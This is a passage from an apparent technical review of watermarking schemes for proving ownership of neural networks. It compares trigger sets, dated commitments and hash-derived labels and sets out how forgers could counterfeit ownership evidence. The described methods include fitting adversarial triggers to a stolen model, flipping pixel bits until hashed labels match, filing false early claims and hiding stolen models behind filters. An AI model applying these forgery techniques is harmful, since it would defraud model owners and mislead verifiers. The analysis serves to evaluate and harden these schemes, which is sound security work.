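This test would catch careless forgers, because models often make the same mistakes. The CIFAR-10 models that Lounici and colleagues trained agreed more often than chance even on random inputs, and models may well agree even more often on misleading photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) also describes a "same mistake effect", in which different models tend to give an adversarial image the same wrong label, even with 1,000 possible labels. That finding concerns *untargeted* examples, for which the attacker accepts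 any wrong label.

Fan and colleagues' forgery is *targeted*, since the forger fixes each label in advance. Targeted examples are harder to transfer between networks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which they did not transfer between network designs. Liu and colleagues later reached a match rate of 69.3% with targeted examples on a CIFAR-10 model of a different design, trained on different data, but they had optimised the images against ten additional models to make them transfer. A forger facing this test wants the examples not to transfer, and may not need to take any extra steps to prevent it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that the methods that fool one network most effectively may also transfer least.

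If too many triggers transfer to independent models, the forger can train a few such models and discard every trigger to which they also give the chosen label. The forger can also design the gradient search to produce triggers that don't transfer. A fingerprinting method by Lukas and others, intended for honest owners, already does this. It adjusts images so that the owner's model and its copies give a chosen wrong label but independent models do not. A thief with the weights could follow the same procedure.

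Liu and colleagues tested this fingerprint alongside the trained triggers of Adi and colleagues. For each method, they recorded the highest match rate among independent models and the lowest among copies that they had retrained a little:

| Image set | Evidence | Highest rate, independent models | Lowest rate, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Trained triggers | 10% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Crafted fingerprint | 28% | 87% |
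| ImageNet, ten classes | Trained triggers | 15% | 32% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Crafted fingerprint | 14% | 46% |
| CelebA (faces) | Trained triggers | 25.7% | 59% |
| CelebA (faces) | Crafted fingerprint | 21% | 36% |

The crafted images separated copies from independent models by a wider margin than the trained triggers did on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but by a narrower margin on the face images. A verifier who compared only these margins would have little reason to suspect that the crafted images were counterfeit.

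The comparison can also count against an honest owner. When Le Merrer and colleagues ran their triggers on unmarked networks, some passed as marked because the alterations were too faint to make the networks misclassify the triggers. These false alarms disappeared only at the strongest alteration the researchers tried.

Zhu and colleagues guard against false alarms with a second list of generated images, the controls, which the model still misclassifies after marking. They score a suspect model by subtracting its accuracy on the controls from its accuracy on the triggers. An independent model should do about equally well on both, while a copy should do better on the triggers. But a forger with the stolen model can test generated images on it, then present the ones it gets right as triggers and the ones it gets wrong as controls, which would give the model the highest possible score.

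The time and money needed for the comparison depend on the disputed model. Liu and colleagues needed 18 minutes on one graphics processor to train an independent CIFAR-10 model, so ten would take three hours. Their face models took 67.5 minutes each. If the disputed model cost millions to train, training several independent models of similar quality may be too expensive, and the verifier would also need suitable training data. Liu and colleagues add that forgers could file repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave, then design triggers to get past them. They advise the judge to limit the number of claims or make them expensive.

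### Checking triggers at registration

A marketplace could compare models before any dispute arises. In the marketplace that Lounici and colleagues propose, the platform sees only the models' answers to the encrypted triggers. Comparing each new model with every earlier one would take too long, so the platform keeps one unmarked *baseline* model. It measures how often the baseline and the new model agree on the triggers, X, and on random inputs, r. It then calculates

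α = X / r

and refuses the registration if α exceeds a set limit. If the two models agree on 40% of the triggers but on only 20% of random inputs, α is 2, which suggests that the triggers are too easy to match.

The check is meant to catch a seller who pads the encrypted list with ordinary, correctly labelled images in order to claim later models. On MNIST, a limit of 1 caught even small amounts of padding, and an inaccurate baseline worked nearly as well as an accurate one. But some honest lists also scored slightly above 1, so Lounici and colleagues tried looser limits. At a limit of 4.5, a list with 60% ordinary digits could pass the check and succeed in claiming later models. They recommend setting the limit by dividing the match rate required for a claim by the average agreement between models, which gives about 2.5 and blocks that list.

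A list with 30% ordinary digits still passes, with an α of about 1.5. Lounici and colleagues consider it harmless because a later model would match 42% of it on average, below the required 45%. But if the triggers behave independently, the number of matches on a list of 100 would vary between models with a standard deviation of about 3, so the false claim would succeed against roughly one later model in five.

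The results on CIFAR-10 were worse. The baseline sometimes gave scores below 1 to lists that were half ordinary photographs, and even with the best baseline a forger could register a list with almost 70% ordinary photographs. Lounici and colleagues calculate an average match rate of 64.8% for such a list, just under the 65% needed for a claim, and conclude that the forger fails. By the same reasoning as before, the forger would succeed about half the time. They also suggest requiring more than 78%, the accuracy of their models, so that a list of only ordinary photographs would fall short. But that would reject some genuine claims, such as Adi and colleagues' claim against their retrained model, which still matched 72% of the triggers.

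The check is also weak against the label-collision attack, in which the forger labels random inputs by querying an older model. For MNIST, the platform can be sure of refusing such a list in the worst case only if the older model and the baseline agree on more than 71% of the inputs. For CIFAR-10, they would have to agree on more than 140%, which is impossible. Lounici and colleagues therefore rely on the match rate that a claim must reach to stop the attack on CIFAR-10.

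Triggers fitted to a stolen model would pass this check easily. If the labels are random and the images don't transfer, the baseline should match about 10% of the labels. With 34.8% agreement on random inputs, α is about 0.29, the same as for an honest list with random labels. The platform would stop this forger only through its separate rule that nobody may claim a model registered before their own.

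### Demanding an unmarked model

In Lee and colleagues' proposal, the judge asks each side for an unmarked version of the model that performs about as well as the disputed one but responds to neither trigger set. An owner who trained a model and then marked it should still have such a version, while the thief took only the marked one.

This is a problem for some honest owners. Adi and colleagues found that marks last longer if the model learns them from the start of training, but a model trained this way has no unmarked version. The owner would have to train a second model, roughly doubling the training compute, or accept a weaker mark.

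A thief can try to make an unmarked version by removing the owner's mark. Lee and colleagues answer that a thief who could do this would have put the cleaned model into service, so there would have been no dispute. This argument doesn't seem to cover every case. If the cleaned model is slightly less accurate, the thief might sell the marked one and keep the cleaned one for court. The thief may also learn how to remove the mark only after the dispute begins, or may want to claim the owner's own product.

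Experiments suggest that an owner's mark can often be removed. Further training reduced the owner's match rate to below 10% on 19 of the 55 marked models while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Training a new network on the marked model's answers did the same for 16. Some marks survived ordinary retraining, but a thief who knew the scheme could remove them by training against imitation triggers. For example, one noise-based mark on CIFAR-10 matched at 99% after ordinary retraining but at under 4% after this attack.

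The forger's own triggers must also fail on the cleaned model, or that model won't count as unmarked. Targeted adversarial examples may fail there anyway. If they don't, the forger can use both models to adjust the images until they fail on the cleaned model but still work on the other, as the fingerprinting method does.

Lee and colleagues compare their proposal to image watermarking, where a judge asks for the unmarked picture. But the pirate in Craver, Memon and colleagues' attack can satisfy the judge with a fake original. A cleaned network creates the same problem, because its weights don't show whether someone trained it before the marked model or derived it from that model afterwards.

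## Does committing to a trigger set in advance stop counterfeits?

A counterfeit trigger set can look like a genuine one and draw the same answers from the model, but it is made later. The owner chooses the triggers before marking the model, while the forger needs the finished model first. Adi and colleagues use commitments to record this order. Their method can defeat a later forger, but only if the owner publishes the commitment early enough and the verifier compares the right dates.

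### From a secret list to a public key

The scheme works as follows for a list of n triggers:

1. The owner samples n inputs and gives each one a wrong label.
2. The owner draws 2n random strings and computes 2n commitments, one for each input and one for each label.
3. The owner publishes the commitments as the *verification key*. The triggers, labels and random strings together form the *marking key*, which stays secret.
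4. The owner trains the model to give the chosen labels.
5. In a dispute, the owner hands the marking key to the verifier, who checks that every label is wrong, that every commitment opens to the claimed input or label, and that the model departs from the labels on at most a fraction ε of the list.

The commitments are hiding, so publishing them doesn't help a thief find the triggers and train them away. They are also binding, which prevents the owner from swapping in better triggers later.

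An owner can use a secret trigger set in only one dispute, because anyone who sees the triggers can retrain a copy of the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues accept this limit where a trusted judge hears the case, and they sketch another version for open verification. In that version, the owner commits to 4n triggers and reveals about half, chosen at random, to show that their labels are wrong. For the rest, the owner uses a *zero-knowledge* proof to convince others that the model gives the committed labels, without revealing those labels. This would expose the lists padded with ordinary, correctly labelled images that Lounici and colleagues worried about, but not a list of the model's own mistakes, because those labels are wrong.

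### Two security games and the case between them

Adi and colleagues define security through games. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing time has only a negligible chance of winning, meaning one that falls faster than any power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows.

The game for *non-trivial ownership* has three steps:

1. The attacker, who has seen no model, outputs a marking key mk′ and a verification key vk′.
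2. An honest owner trains a model, generates a separate pair of keys, mk and vk, and marks the model to produce M.
3. The attacker wins if M passes verification with mk′ and vk′.

The game for *unforgeability* gives the attacker the model but fixes the verification key:

1. An honest owner trains a model, generates mk and vk, and marks the model to produce M.
2. The attacker receives M and vk, may ask for the true label of any input, and outputs a marking key mk′ and a model M′, which may be an altered copy of M.
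3. The attacker wins if M′ passes verification with mk′ and the owner's vk.

In the first game, the binding property stops the attacker from changing the list after the model appears. In the second, the attacker would have to break the commitment scheme to open commitments that somebody else made.

A forger with a stolen model has already seen M and doesn't need the owner's vk, because the verification procedure accepts any matching pair of keys. Suppose the forger collects 100 inputs that the model misclassifies, keeps the model's wrong answers as labels, draws 200 random strings and computes 200 commitments. The forger passes every check without breaking any cryptography, because the labels are wrong, the commitments open correctly for the forger who made them, and the model outputs all 100 labels.

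As a safeguard, Adi and colleagues add the condition that the verification key be published before anyone runs the verification. This could be done on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain. Read literally, the condition is too weak, because a forger who steals a model in March and publishes a key in April would still meet it at a hearing in May. To recreate the first game, the key has to be public before the claimant could have had the model, so the verifier needs dates for both the key and the model.

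Their remark that random triggers make gradient-based attacks "extremely hard" doesn't solve the problem either. Honest owners are supposed to sample their triggers at random, but the verification procedure doesn't test whether a claimant did so, and a commitment to crafted images looks exactly like a commitment to random ones. Kallas and Furon note that no experiments back the remark, and they find it strange that a paper so careful about commitments leaves out adversarial examples.

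Watermarks that don't use trigger sets can have the same gap. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) hides a string of bits in the internal states of spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses. On an unmarked model, an honest random key matched 13 of 32 bits, but a claimant who inspected the model before choosing which states to read and what bits to expect matched all 32 without changing a weight.

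Riaño and colleagues therefore make a timestamp part of their scheme. Before releasing a model, the owner sends an outside timestamp service a commitment to the key, the owner's identity, a release identifier and a hash of the exact marked model. The hash ties the key to that model. A dispute reveals the secrets to everyone present, so if the commitment didn't name its owner, one of those people could later open it and claim the old date.

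### What the dates settle

Suppose an owner publishes a commitment to a trigger set in January and releases the model in February. A forger copies the model in March and commits to a counterfeit set in April. The model's outputs match both sets perfectly, but the forger had weeks to fit the April set to the model, so that match is not evidence of ownership. Liu and colleagues conclude that dated commitments defeat this kind of forgery, because the forger needs the model, which becomes available only after the owner has committed. This seems right for simple after-the-fact counterfeits, provided the model was not stolen before the January commitment.

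Many owners never publish a commitment. Liu and colleagues knew of no timestamped model when they wrote, partly because timestamping needs a trusted third party or a blockchain. If neither side has a date, the verifier must again compare two lists that both match. If only the forger has a date, a rule that favours the earliest commitment awards ownership to the forger.

A stricter verifier could require a commitment made before the model's release. A forger's April commitment would then be too late for a model on public sale since February, but the owner can't meet the requirement either, so neither claim succeeds. The owner would need other evidence, such as the unmarked version of the model that Lee and colleagues want each side to produce, but a thief may be able to fake that.

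Retraining a model may show which of two trigger sets was trained in first, but it doesn't expose counterfeits made without training the model. When Adi and colleagues trained a second trigger set into an already marked model and then retrained it, the original set survived while the match rate on the newer one dropped sharply. Fan and colleagues' untrained counterfeits, however, survived retraining about as well as genuine triggers.

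The worst case for the owner is a forger who commits first. Suppose an employee or early customer copies the finished model in January and commits to a counterfeit in February, and the owner commits in March, just before release. In such disputes, *DAWN* (2019), a scheme that marks stolen copies through the answers a model gives to customers, treats the model whose commitment appeared first as the original. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that an attacker who registers before the true owner then wins. That objection concerned attackers who train a second mark into the model, but it applies equally to counterfeits. If the forger's commitment also covers the model, the February date proves that the forger had a copy by then but doesn't show who trained it.

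An owner can close most of this window by committing sooner. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the triggers don't depend on the model, so the owner can publish commitments to them in December, before training starts, and commit to the finished model later. Nobody can fit a list of triggers to a model that doesn't exist yet. If the forger's February commitment includes the stolen model, the verifier can also run the owner's December triggers on it, and they will match unless the forger removed the mark first. Owners who derive their triggers from a trained model, as Le Merrer and colleagues do, can't commit this early.

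An early date is also weaker evidence if a claimant can register many lists. Riaño and colleagues warn that registering many keys raises the chance that one will later match somebody else's model. At a threshold of 28 matches out of 100, a claimant who registers three million random lists can expect about one to match any given ten-class model. A verifier can compensate by requiring log₂ N extra bits of rarity from a claimant who registered N lists, or 21.5 bits for three million. The verifier must know N to do this, so the institution that records the dates would also have to count each claimant's registrations.

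### Early commitments that match later models

A claimant may not need millions of lists, since Liu and colleagues showed that a single, honestly dated list can match models that other people train later. In their scenario, the accuser steals nothing and falsely claims that an innocent developer copied the accuser's model.

The accuser trains an ordinary model and several helper models for the same task, ten for CIFAR-10. The accuser then uses the combined gradients of all these models to alter ordinary images until the models tend to mislabel them. No pixel value may change by more than 16, so a person can still see what each picture shows. The accuser commits to the ordinary model and a list of the altered images with their wrong labels, gets a timestamp, and waits for a later model to accuse. Because networks tend to share such mistakes, that model is likely to give many of the committed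 labels.

This attack follows the rules of the non-trivial ownership game, since the accuser fixes both keys before the target model exists. Adi and colleagues give a proof that such an attacker almost never wins, but it fails here because it assumes an accurate model will mislabel few of the listed images. Accuracy is an average over all meaningful images, and an attacker can pick the ones that models tend to get wrong. The rules don't forbid training models to find them.

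Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes. Two were the trained triggers of Adi and colleagues and of *DAWN*. The other four were the "Entangled" watermark; a "blind" watermark whose triggers closely resemble ordinary images; the crafted fingerprint of Lukas and others; and dataset inference, which looks for signs that a model learned from the accuser's training data.

They set a strict threshold for each scheme at the lowest match rate among slightly retrained copies of a model. Their middle threshold, which they consider the most realistic, is halfway between the strict threshold and the highest match rate among independent models. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in the hardest setting, where the accused model differed from the accuser's in both design and training data.

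| Scheme | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Match rate of false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Blind watermark | 61.5% | 100% | 94.3% |
| *DAWN* | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Lukas and others | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

Every false claim passed the middle threshold. Liu and colleagues write that only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but by their figures *DAWN* also did in this setting. Dataset inference uses a different score, and the false claim against it reached the maximum.

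The three rates of 94.3% come from schemes where the accuser could accept any wrong label the models gave. Entangled and *DAWN* set the label, which made the attack harder on CIFAR-10 but not on a ten-class version of ImageNet, where the rate was 87.6% when the scheme set the label and 72.6% when it didn't. An accuser's model with only 75.0% accuracy was enough to beat all the middle thresholds against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy.

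The accuser also succeeded against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, whose design and training data Liu and colleagues didn't know. The false claim under the scheme of Adi and colleagues matched 68.4% of the triggers, above the strict threshold of 59%. This result is weaker than it looks because the task had only two labels, so at least 68 of 100 randomly drawn labels would match by luck about once in 5,000 tries. A verifier who insists on 20 bits of rarity, or odds of about one in a million, would require 74 matches and reject the claim, but would also reject a genuine claim against a retrained copy that scored 59%.

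### Remedies and their limits

One proposal is for accusers to prove cryptographically that they followed the prescribed procedure when making their evidence. Liu and colleagues explain that this fails for trained triggers because, although the proof can cover the training, the accuser chooses the images beforehand and can choose adversarial ones. For fingerprints the proof could work, but it would have to include the training of the accuser's model, which they think would take far too much computation.

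The judge could choose the triggers instead. An owner would request a list for each new model and train the model on it, so a forger couldn't pick convenient images. This should stop both the early false claim and the late counterfeit. But every owner would have to deal with the judge for every model, even though few models end up in a dispute. This approach also can't work for *DAWN*, whose triggers come from customers' queries. For *DAWN*, Liu and colleagues suggest that customers sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them, though a customer could collude with the accuser.

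Innocent developers could also protect themselves with *adversarial training*, which teaches a model to label altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% and accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced match rate is still above the middle threshold of 29.0% for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, although Liu and colleagues describe the defence as potentially effective. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, and an accuser can defeat it by altering the images more.

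In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied fingerprints that compare the outputs of two models. They found that an accuser can register images so easy that independent models all give the same confident answer. Their remedy requires the outputs to encode a signature fixed in advance, and it stopped every false claim in their tests. Those tests covered fingerprints, however, and the results for Entangled and *DAWN* show that fixing the labels in advance isn't enough for trigger sets.

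The most practical remedy may be to combine commitment dates with the comparison test on independent models. A forger can defeat the test alone by fitting triggers to the stolen model, but has to see that model first, so the commitment will have a late date. A forger who commits before seeing the model needs triggers that work on many models, and the test should flag those. The combination still fails against a thief who obtains the model and commits before the owner does, because that thief's triggers can be both early and specific to the model.

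## Does it help to compute the labels from a hash of the triggers?

With *ROSE*, Kallas and Furon tried to make late forgery infeasible, even when the owner never recorded a date, by not letting the claimant choose the labels. The owner picks ordinary images from the training data, computes their labels with a hash function, and trains the model on these pairs along with the rest of the data. In a dispute, the verifier recomputes the labels and compares them with the model's answers.

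A label computed from a hash of the trigger doesn't depend on what the picture shows. With ten classes, about one label in ten will be correct by chance, so the verifier can't apply Adi and colleagues' rule that every label must be wrong. An unrelated model still has a one in ten chance of matching the label on each trigger.

### Rarity and work

In *ROSE*, the verifier considers both the rarity of the match and the *work*, which is the amount of computation a forger would need to produce evidence that passes.

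Suppose a claimant presents 40 triggers for a model with ten classes, and the verifier requires 33 matches. The rarity is

R = −log₂ Σ C(40, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(40 − j), summed over j from 33 to 40,

which comes to 86.5 bits. (Kallas and Furon give 86 bits in their table and 97 in their text. The larger figure would be about right for 35 matches.)

A trigger set can have high rarity and still be easy to forge. If the verifier lets claimants choose their labels, a forger can collect 40 inputs that the model misclassifies and label each one with the model's wrong answer. All 40 labels then match, which gives a rarity of 132.9 bits, but finding the inputs takes only a few hundred queries. Kallas and Furon therefore compare three ways of setting the labels by how much work a forger must do under each.

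### Three levels of protection

At level 0, the claimant discloses a seed, a number from which a public generator computes a random-looking sequence of labels. The claimant can no longer pick each label to suit its image, but a forger can choose a seed, compute the labels, and then craft an adversarial example for each one. If each gradient step counts as two runs of the network, forging s triggers with g steps per image takes 2gs runs. For 40 triggers and 100 steps per image, that is 8,000 runs, fewer than the 10,000 needed to test the model once on the CIFAR-10 test set.

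At level 1, each label is the hash of its own trigger, reduced to one of the c classes. Altering an image to fit its label now changes the label, which looks like a serious obstacle. The forger gets round it in two stages:

1. The forger alters an image until the model gives it some wrong label with high confidence.
2. The forger flips the lowest bit of one pixel, recomputes the hash, and repeats with other pixels until the hash gives that same label.

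Flipping a pixel's lowest bit changes its brightness by one step out of 256. This almost never changes the model's answer, but it produces a completely new hash. With c classes, the new hash has a 1/c chance of giving the label the forger wants, so the forger needs about c tries per trigger. For 40 triggers and ten classes, that is about 400 hashes, which a laptop can compute in well under a second.

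The forger could even do without gradients. Adi and colleagues' marked CIFAR-10 model gets about 619 test photographs wrong, and for about 62 of them the label computed from the hash should already match the model's wrong answer. That is enough for a list of 40 unaltered photographs.

At level 2, the owner hashes all the triggers together and uses the result to set every label. Flipping one bit in one image redraws all 40 labels, so the forger can't settle the triggers one at a time, and a try with 30 matches is no closer to success than a try with 3. Each try succeeds with probability 2^(−R), so the forger needs 2^R tries on average.

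| Level | What sets a trigger's label | Forger's work | Example: 40 triggers, 10 classes, 33 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A seed the claimant chooses | 2gs network runs | 8,000 runs |
| 1 | The hash of that trigger | 2gs network runs and cs hashes | 8,000 runs and 400 hashes |
| 2 | The hash of the whole list | 2^R hashes | About 2^86.5, or 1.1 × 10²⁶, hashes |

Forging takes far more tries at level 2 than at level 1 because all the labels have to come out right in the same try, so the ten tries per trigger multiply instead of adding up. Hashing the triggers in small groups would give little protection. With groups of five, the forger would need about 100,000 tries for each of the eight groups, or 800,000 hashes for a perfect match.

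Each try at level 2 takes little compute. The forger runs the model once on each image, records the answers, and from then on only computes hashes and compares lists. The forger may not even need to alter the images, since 40 images can be ordered in about 2^159 ways, and each order gives a new hash if the images are hashed in sequence. The obstacle is the number of tries. At a billion a second, 2^86.5 tries take about 3.5 billion years, and a million such machines would still need 3,500 years.

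Level 2 also stops a forger from drawing labels fairly for many pictures and keeping only those that match. This works at level 1 because each picture keeps its label when others are removed. At level 2, removing a picture changes the labels of all the others, so every selection counts as a new try.

Longer trigger lists help the owner far more at level 2 than at level 0. Doubling the list doubles the forger's work at level 0, but roughly squares it at level 2 if the required share of matches stays the same. With 128 triggers and 106 required matches, the rarity is about 274 bits. Lower thresholds and fewer classes make forgery easier.

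### What the estimate rests on

Kallas and Furon derived the figure of 2^R analytically and did not test it by attacking a level 2 list and counting the tries. Their analysis assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, so that the forger can do no better than guess. The properties in NIST's definition don't guarantee this, because a function could be impossible to invert and still produce some labels more often than others.

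The step from hash to label needs the same care. Suppose a careless implementation chooses among 100 labels by taking one byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, and using its remainder after division by 100. Labels 0 to 55 then come up for three of the 256 byte values, and the others for only two. A forger could craft images that the model assigns to the more common labels, which would raise the chance of each match by about 17% and reduce the work for 33 matches by between seven and eight bits. This bias is easy to avoid, but only if somebody checks for it.

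Kallas and Furon also call the forger's task "NP hard", but that doesn't prove the scheme is secure. NP-hardness describes how hard a problem's worst cases become as the problem grows, whereas the forger faces one particular hash function and a list of fixed length. The random-function assumption is a better argument for security, and it seems reasonable for a well-studied hash function.

Level 2 doesn't stop a forger who is willing to train the stolen model. The forger can pick new images, compute their labels by the rules, and train the model to output those labels, so the list passes without any search. A high match count at level 2 is therefore good evidence that somebody trained the labels in, but if two claimants both have such lists, the verifier must still compare dates or test which mark is older.

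### How well the owner's triggers survive

The experiments in *ROSE* concern the owner's side of the dispute. Kallas and Furon marked image classifiers with lists of 40 to 128 triggers, then applied changes a thief might make: *fine-tuning* (a little further training), *quantization* (storing the weights less precisely), *pruning* (setting some weights to zero) and JPEG compression of the incoming images. They judged the scheme robust enough. Compression by a suspect service can change the model's answer but not the claimed label, because the verifier hashes the original images.

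These tests also matter for forgery because the verifier has to set the threshold low enough for an altered copy to pass. If the verifier accepts 33 matches instead of 40, the rarity falls from 132.9 bits to 86.5, and the forger's work falls by a factor of about 90 trillion. The forger still has plenty of work left in this example, but at level 2 any fragility in the genuine mark directly reduces it.

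Longer lists also have a drawback for the owner. *RoSe-Mix* (El Hajjar, Lansari and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Kallas co-wrote, warns that giving hash labels to more of the training images can make the model worse at its ordinary task.

### Chained labels and a published record

Li, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Solving the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, came to hashed labels while working on a different problem. A thief can put a filter in front of a stolen model that recognises triggers and returns other labels for them. Noise patterns and stamped images are easy to recognise, so Li, Wang and Zhu wanted triggers that look exactly like customers' queries, and chose ordinary training images. They then had to stop other people from presenting their own ordinary images with odd labels as triggers.

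Earlier schemes such as *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) turn a secret code into a trigger. Li, Wang and Zhu reversed the direction and computed the code from the trigger:

1. The owner picks N training images, where N is a power of two, and a key that identifies the owner.
2. The owner hashes each image tₙ to get a code cₙ.
3. The first label is L(Key‖c₁), where L turns a string into a label and ‖ joins two strings.
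4. Each later label is L(bₙ‖cₙ), where b₂ = h(Key‖c₁), bₙ = h(bₙ₋₁‖cₙ₋₁) after that, and h is a hash function.
5. The owner hashes the codes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This value is a *Merkle hash*, and it changes if any image changes.
6. The owner trains the model on the images and labels, and records the key and the Merkle hash on a distributed ledger, which dates them.

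In a dispute, the owner submits the images in shuffled order and reveals the right order only after the model has classified them. Shuffling keeps a thief's filter from computing the labels as the queries arrive. The verifier then checks the images against the recorded Merkle hash, recomputes the labels and counts the matches.

Li, Wang and Zhu prove that a false claim against an innocent model becomes exponentially less likely to succeed as N grows, for any threshold above the chance rate. With C classes, the probability of a perfect match is C^(−N). This result is the earlier binomial calculation written as an upper bound, and it applies to a claimant who can't change the images after recording them.

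A forger who already has the model isn't bound in that way, and the chain is a weak obstacle. Each label depends on its own image and the ones before it, but not on later ones. The forger can start with an image that the model mislabels, flip pixel bits until the first label matches the model's answer, keep that image fixed, and move on to the second. With ten classes, each image takes about ten tries, so a list of 128 takes about 1,280 hashes. The result passes every check except the date. Without the ledger, the scheme protects about as well as level 1 of *ROSE*. If the labels depended on the Merkle hash, changing any image would redraw every label, and the forger would have to do the level 2 search.

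The scheme does well at what it was designed to do, which is to make triggers hard to tell from ordinary queries. Li, Wang and Zhu scored trigger types from 0, where a filter separates the two perfectly, to 1, where it can only guess. With filters trained on 500 examples of each, triggers that were ordinary images scored 0.99, and four other kinds of trigger scored 0.08 or below.

Mislabelling ordinary training images also lowered accuracy only slightly. In the conference version, *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, increasing the number of triggers from 25 to 100 lowered accuracy from 92.64% to 92.49% on CIFAR-10, from 99.33% to 99.26% on MNIST, and from 72.66% to 72.39% on Caltech-101. The four other kinds of trigger lowered it by about as much. *ROSE* also mislabels ordinary training images, so it probably has a similar effect on accuracy at this scale.

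Li, Wang and Zhu describe a way to cheat that no hash rule prevents. Alice records a key and a Merkle hash without training any model. She and Bob later steal Carol's model, and Bob sells access to it behind a filter that recognises Alice's images and returns her labels. When Carol accuses Bob, Alice produces earlier-dated evidence that matches the filter's answers perfectly. A level 2 list would work equally well, because Bob's filter returns the required labels and nobody has to search.

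They conclude that black-box testing, a publicly known scheme and a reliable timestamp can't all hold together. This seems a little too pessimistic. Carol's own copy of the model would match her triggers but not Alice's, which should make a verifier suspicious, and an inspection of Bob's service would expose the filter. But the attack shows that black-box matches are evidence about a whole service, which may contain more than the model.

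### Later schemes from the same researchers

Li and Wang later worked with Zhu and colleagues on triggers that carry correct labels. A hash can't set those labels, because the image determines them.

*Mixer* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) addresses another weakness of *ROSE*, whose secret list, like that of Adi and colleagues, can be used in only one dispute. It replaces the list with secret weights chosen by the owner, who blends images from several classes in those proportions, adds a white circle in one corner, and trains the model to respond to such blends. The verifier gets the weights and makes new blends for each test.

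The recipe held up well on CIFAR-10. The model gave the expected response to 98.9% of new blends. The rate was 99.19% after fine-tuning and 89.1% after JPEG compression. One form of quantization cut the rate to zero, but it also cut the model's accuracy to 9%, which makes the copy useless. Both the response rate and accuracy fell steeply once pruning removed more than about 40% of the weights.

Forgers did much better than under *ROSE*. Random fake keys matched 51.1% of the time on MNIST and 38.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10% on an unmarked model. The excess seems to come from the watermark, since a model trained to respond to one blend also responds to similar ones. Kallas and Furon calculate that if genuine keys match at least 80% of the time and fake ones at most 50%, about 130 queries keep both kinds of error at 5%. A 5% error rate amounts to 4.3 bits, against 86.5 in the *ROSE*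 example.

More queries would lower the error for an average fake key, but those match rates are averages over 1,000 random keys. A forger can test many keys and keep the best, and more queries would only confirm its match rate. Kallas and Furon call their test unrealistic because they gave the forger the circle, the number of blended classes and the way owners draw their weights. A forger could plausibly know all of this, since the rules for drawing weights are part of a published scheme and the circle is visible in any trigger that becomes public.

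*RoSe-Mix* combines the two ideas by bringing a hash back into the choice of blends. Random fake keys then match less often:

| Image set | Fake keys, *Mixer* | Fake keys, *RoSe-Mix* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.1% | 20.78% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.3% | 15.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.4% | 15.0% |
| GTSRB | 12.2% | 4.69% |

These rates are still above chance, which is 10% for the first three image sets and about 2.3% for the 43 traffic signs in GTSRB. A verifier would overstate rarity by computing it from the chance rate. As in the *Mixer* test, the forger guesses keys at random and doesn't search for a good one.

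El Hajjar and colleagues argue that breaking their scheme is exponentially hard in the size of the secret key. But key size sets only an upper limit on the difficulty, because a forger can use any key that reaches the threshold. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which watermarks models that control robots, makes this distinction explicitly. Its keys are 128 bits long, but at the strictest threshold for which it measured the error rate directly, about one false key in 1,000 passes. A forger would therefore expect to succeed after about 1,000 guesses, a difficulty of about 10 bits.

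## Does it help to generate the triggers themselves from a key?

A rule that computes labels from the triggers still lets the claimant choose the images, and a forger can search through many to find ones that suit. A stricter scheme computes the images too. Li, Wang and Zhu describe the general form of such schemes before reversing it in their own design. In the general form, the owner creates a secret key, a public procedure expands it into a series of codes, and two more public procedures turn each code into an image and a label. In a dispute, the claimant submits only the key and the verifier computes the rest, so the claimant cannot submit an image fitted to the model.

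### A chain of hashed images

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Secure neural network watermarking protocol against forging attack*, proposed an early version. (They are a different group from Zhu, Liang and colleagues, who made triggers with a diffusion model.) They had in mind a forger with only query access, who records the model's answers. In their protocol, an authority publishes two hash functions. H_X turns an image and a key into another image of the same size, and H_Y turns an image into a number. For a model with N classes, the steps are:

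1. The owner picks a starting image X₁ and a secret key k.
2. The owner computes each further image from the one before it: Xₗ = H_X(Xₗ₋₁, k), for l from 2 to L.
3. The owner labels each image with yₗ, the remainder when H_Y(Xₗ) is divided by N.
4. The owner trains the model on the L images and labels along with the ordinary data.
5. In a dispute, the owner submits X₁ and k. The authority recomputes the images and labels, runs the images through the model, and accepts the claim if at least τ labels match.

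Standard hash functions return short strings, so Zhu and colleagues build H_X from many hashes. They cut the image into blocks of 32 pixel values, append the key to each block, and hash the result with SHA-256. The 256-bit output gives 32 new pixel values of eight bits each. A CIFAR-10 image has 96 blocks. The starting image can be any picture, but every image after it looks like random noise. For the label, they hash the whole image with SHA-256. The result is such a large number that all remainders are almost equally likely, which avoids the bias that a single byte would cause.

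They chose L and τ so that an owner whose triggers each still work with probability 99% would pass at least 99% of the time, and a random key would pass with probability at most 10⁻³².

| Classes | Triggers (L) | Required matches (τ) | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 135 | 130 | 106.6 bits |
| 10 | 38 | 36 | 110.4 bits |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 112.0 bits |

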